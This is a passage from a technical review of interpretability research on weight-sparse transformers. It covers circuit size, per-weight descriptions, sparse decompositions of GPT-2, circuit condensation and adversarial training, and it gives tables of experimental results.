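| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", right |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", right |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]", wrong |

Gao and colleagues tested the model on both kinds of misleading input, and it made the predicted mistake each time. The tests with long lists used the full, unpruned model, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so sparse training had not caused this weakness. As with the extra repeated name in Wang and colleagues' study, the explanation correctly predicted the model's behaviour on inputs where the model failed.

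The circuit that Gao and colleagues describe is smaller than the one the model uses. They removed some components by hand because they seemed redundant, then strengthened the remaining signals to compensate. One of the removed components was an attention layer that amplifies the depth estimate. Removing its contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a scaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the copy reproduced more than four fifths of the layer's effect on the loss. Gao and colleagues consider the remainder negligible, but they did not check whether it matters more on unusual code.

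The published diagram has seven nodes and four connections. It leaves out components including 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each in this way. The bracket result is good evidence that a small circuit can predict failures on new inputs, but it doesn't show how often small circuits do so.

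### Descriptions of single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of individual weights that hold across a model's whole training distribution. They set one non-zero weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and gave them to a language model. The language model then wrote short programs meant to identify where the weight matters, using conditions such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

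To score a program, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the program applied. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in those places lowers the loss to 2.001, the program has recovered 90% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the program did not apply, which should recover very little. A program passed if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

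The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. Passing in the last column required a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
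| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract's range of 12 to 31% for sparse models does not match these results, but the sparse models did better on every measure. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed the strictest test.

The new samples came from the same source as the text used to write the descriptions, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explicitly excluded distribution shift from their study. The descriptions also identify when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most are based on particular tokens, with at most a few neighbouring words. Such a description could fail on unfamiliar text even if the weight still had the same function there.

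### Sparse versions of existing models

Sparse training produces a new model, but people mostly want to understand the dense models already in use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one that was already trained, with a translator at every layer to convert the activations of either model into those of the other. Training penalised translation errors and changes in the dense model's output when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

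They then altered one channel in a four-layer sparse model so that it represented a single quotation mark instead of a double one, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in a task about whether to end a line with a colon. These preliminary results show that the dense model has usable information corresponding to the sparse channel, but not that it processes the information through the same circuit.

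Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate each weight matrix W of a finished model as a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. If h is the input to the matrix, the method minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a small sample of text, with a limit on the number of non-zero entries in A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can then ablate these units as they would neurons.

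When Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, small errors accumulated across layers and the loss on held-out text was 3.90. Adjusting only the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing this second model's circuits did little or no harm, so those circuits were not necessary. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' method, because the model had no limit on active neurons and about 32% of its weights were non-zero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

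The main circuit tests used held-out examples of the same tasks, so they do not show how well the sparse version follows the original on shifted inputs. It may follow the original poorly there, because an input direction that rarely occurs in the sample adds little to the formula's average error. The method can therefore approximate that direction badly while keeping the average error low, as low-rank simplification can.

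Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no text and weights all directions equally. When both versions approximated one GPT-2 matrix with a quarter as many non-zero entries, the relative error in the weights was 0.366 for this version and 0.415 for the version fitted to text. The version fitted to text still gave better predictions on held-out text from the same source. Testing both on a different kind of text would show whether fitting to familiar inputs harms generalisation.

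### Retraining a model to concentrate a behaviour

Circuit Condensation changes a finished model so that one chosen behaviour needs fewer connections. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, describes a loop that starts with every connection in place:

1. Rank the connections with attribution patching and remove the weakest 30%.
2. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced network gives the same probabilities as the original model.
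3. Keep the change if accuracy on the behaviour stays within five percentage points and perplexity on a mixed set of other prompts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The study covered eight models and four behaviours, including indirect-object identification and the completion of repeated sequences. In 30 of 32 cases, the resulting circuits were smaller than those found by attribution patching on the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without training the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 cases. Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the weights, and a small circuit in the retrained model does not imply that the original had one.

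On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 attention heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It included five of the eight backup name movers. A circuit of similar accuracy from the unchanged model had 61 heads, including seven of the backups. Condensation thus removed some known redundancy from the circuit, although the omitted heads were still in the retrained model.

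Across all cases, the condensed circuits typically chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. These prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, so this figure is weak evidence that the circuits would match the model on new kinds of sentence.

Senthil Kumar also tested the retrained models, with every connection restored, on general text that the loop had not used. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven percentage points. More than half of the models would have failed the 5% limit if the loop had checked Wikipedia articles instead of its own prompts. Retraining preserved performance better on the text that the loop checked than on other text.

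The condensed circuits captured some of the original models' mistakes. They predicted errors with a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of equal size from the unchanged models. The comparison gives condensation an advantage, because a circuit cut to that size without retraining may hardly work. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, circuits cut without retraining were no better than guessing in two of three runs.

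### Circuit size depends on the faithfulness target

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, studied adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs altered to cause as much error as possible. This training does not aim for small circuits. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and six times with attacks that slightly shifted the internal vectors representing each word. The strongest attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 nats and the most robust model's by 0.36. Both models chose the right name in more than 99% of indirect-object prompts.

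The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections attribution patching needed to reach each level of faithfulness on that task. Elimadi repeated the experiment with a second collection of training text.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary | Robust | Ordinary, second text | Robust, second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
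| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

With the first collection of text, the ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the models tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model's circuit is one eighth the size at 95%. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% is weak evidence, because it did not recur with the second collection and Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. The sizes tested also roughly doubled each time, so a circuit reported as having 1,000 connections may have needed as few as 513. The evidence for the robust models' advantage at 90% and 95% is much stronger, since it appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and again with the second collection.

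The two kinds of model have equally large circuits at 85%, but the ordinary model needs about half of all its connections to reach 95%. A comparison at 85% alone would therefore miss many connections that contribute to the ordinary model's answers. Elimadi did not test whether these connections help on new kinds of prompt.

The robust model had a smaller circuit at high faithfulness and was harder to attack, so a small circuit need not be a sign of fragility. However, the attacks changed internal word vectors, not the wording or structure of the sentences. The robust model was also worse at distinguishing later years from earlier ones in the task about when a war ended.

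Circuit sizes are even harder to compare across studies because researchers count different things. Gao and colleagues count each weight as a connection, whereas Senthil Kumar counts links between whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks and leaves out the adapter. A circuit with three of Senthil Kumar's connections can therefore contain a great many weights. Circuit size also depends on the search method. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar's loop stopped at 58 connections, while a method that trained the mask and adapter together found a circuit with five. This second method found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 cases.

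A smaller circuit doesn't always have simpler parts, either. Gao and colleagues tested whether each component in a circuit could work with only two values. Allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but generally made this simplification less accurate. For example, a description of the bracket circuit that recorded only whether the depth channel was on or off would miss the gradual weakening that makes the model fail on long lists.
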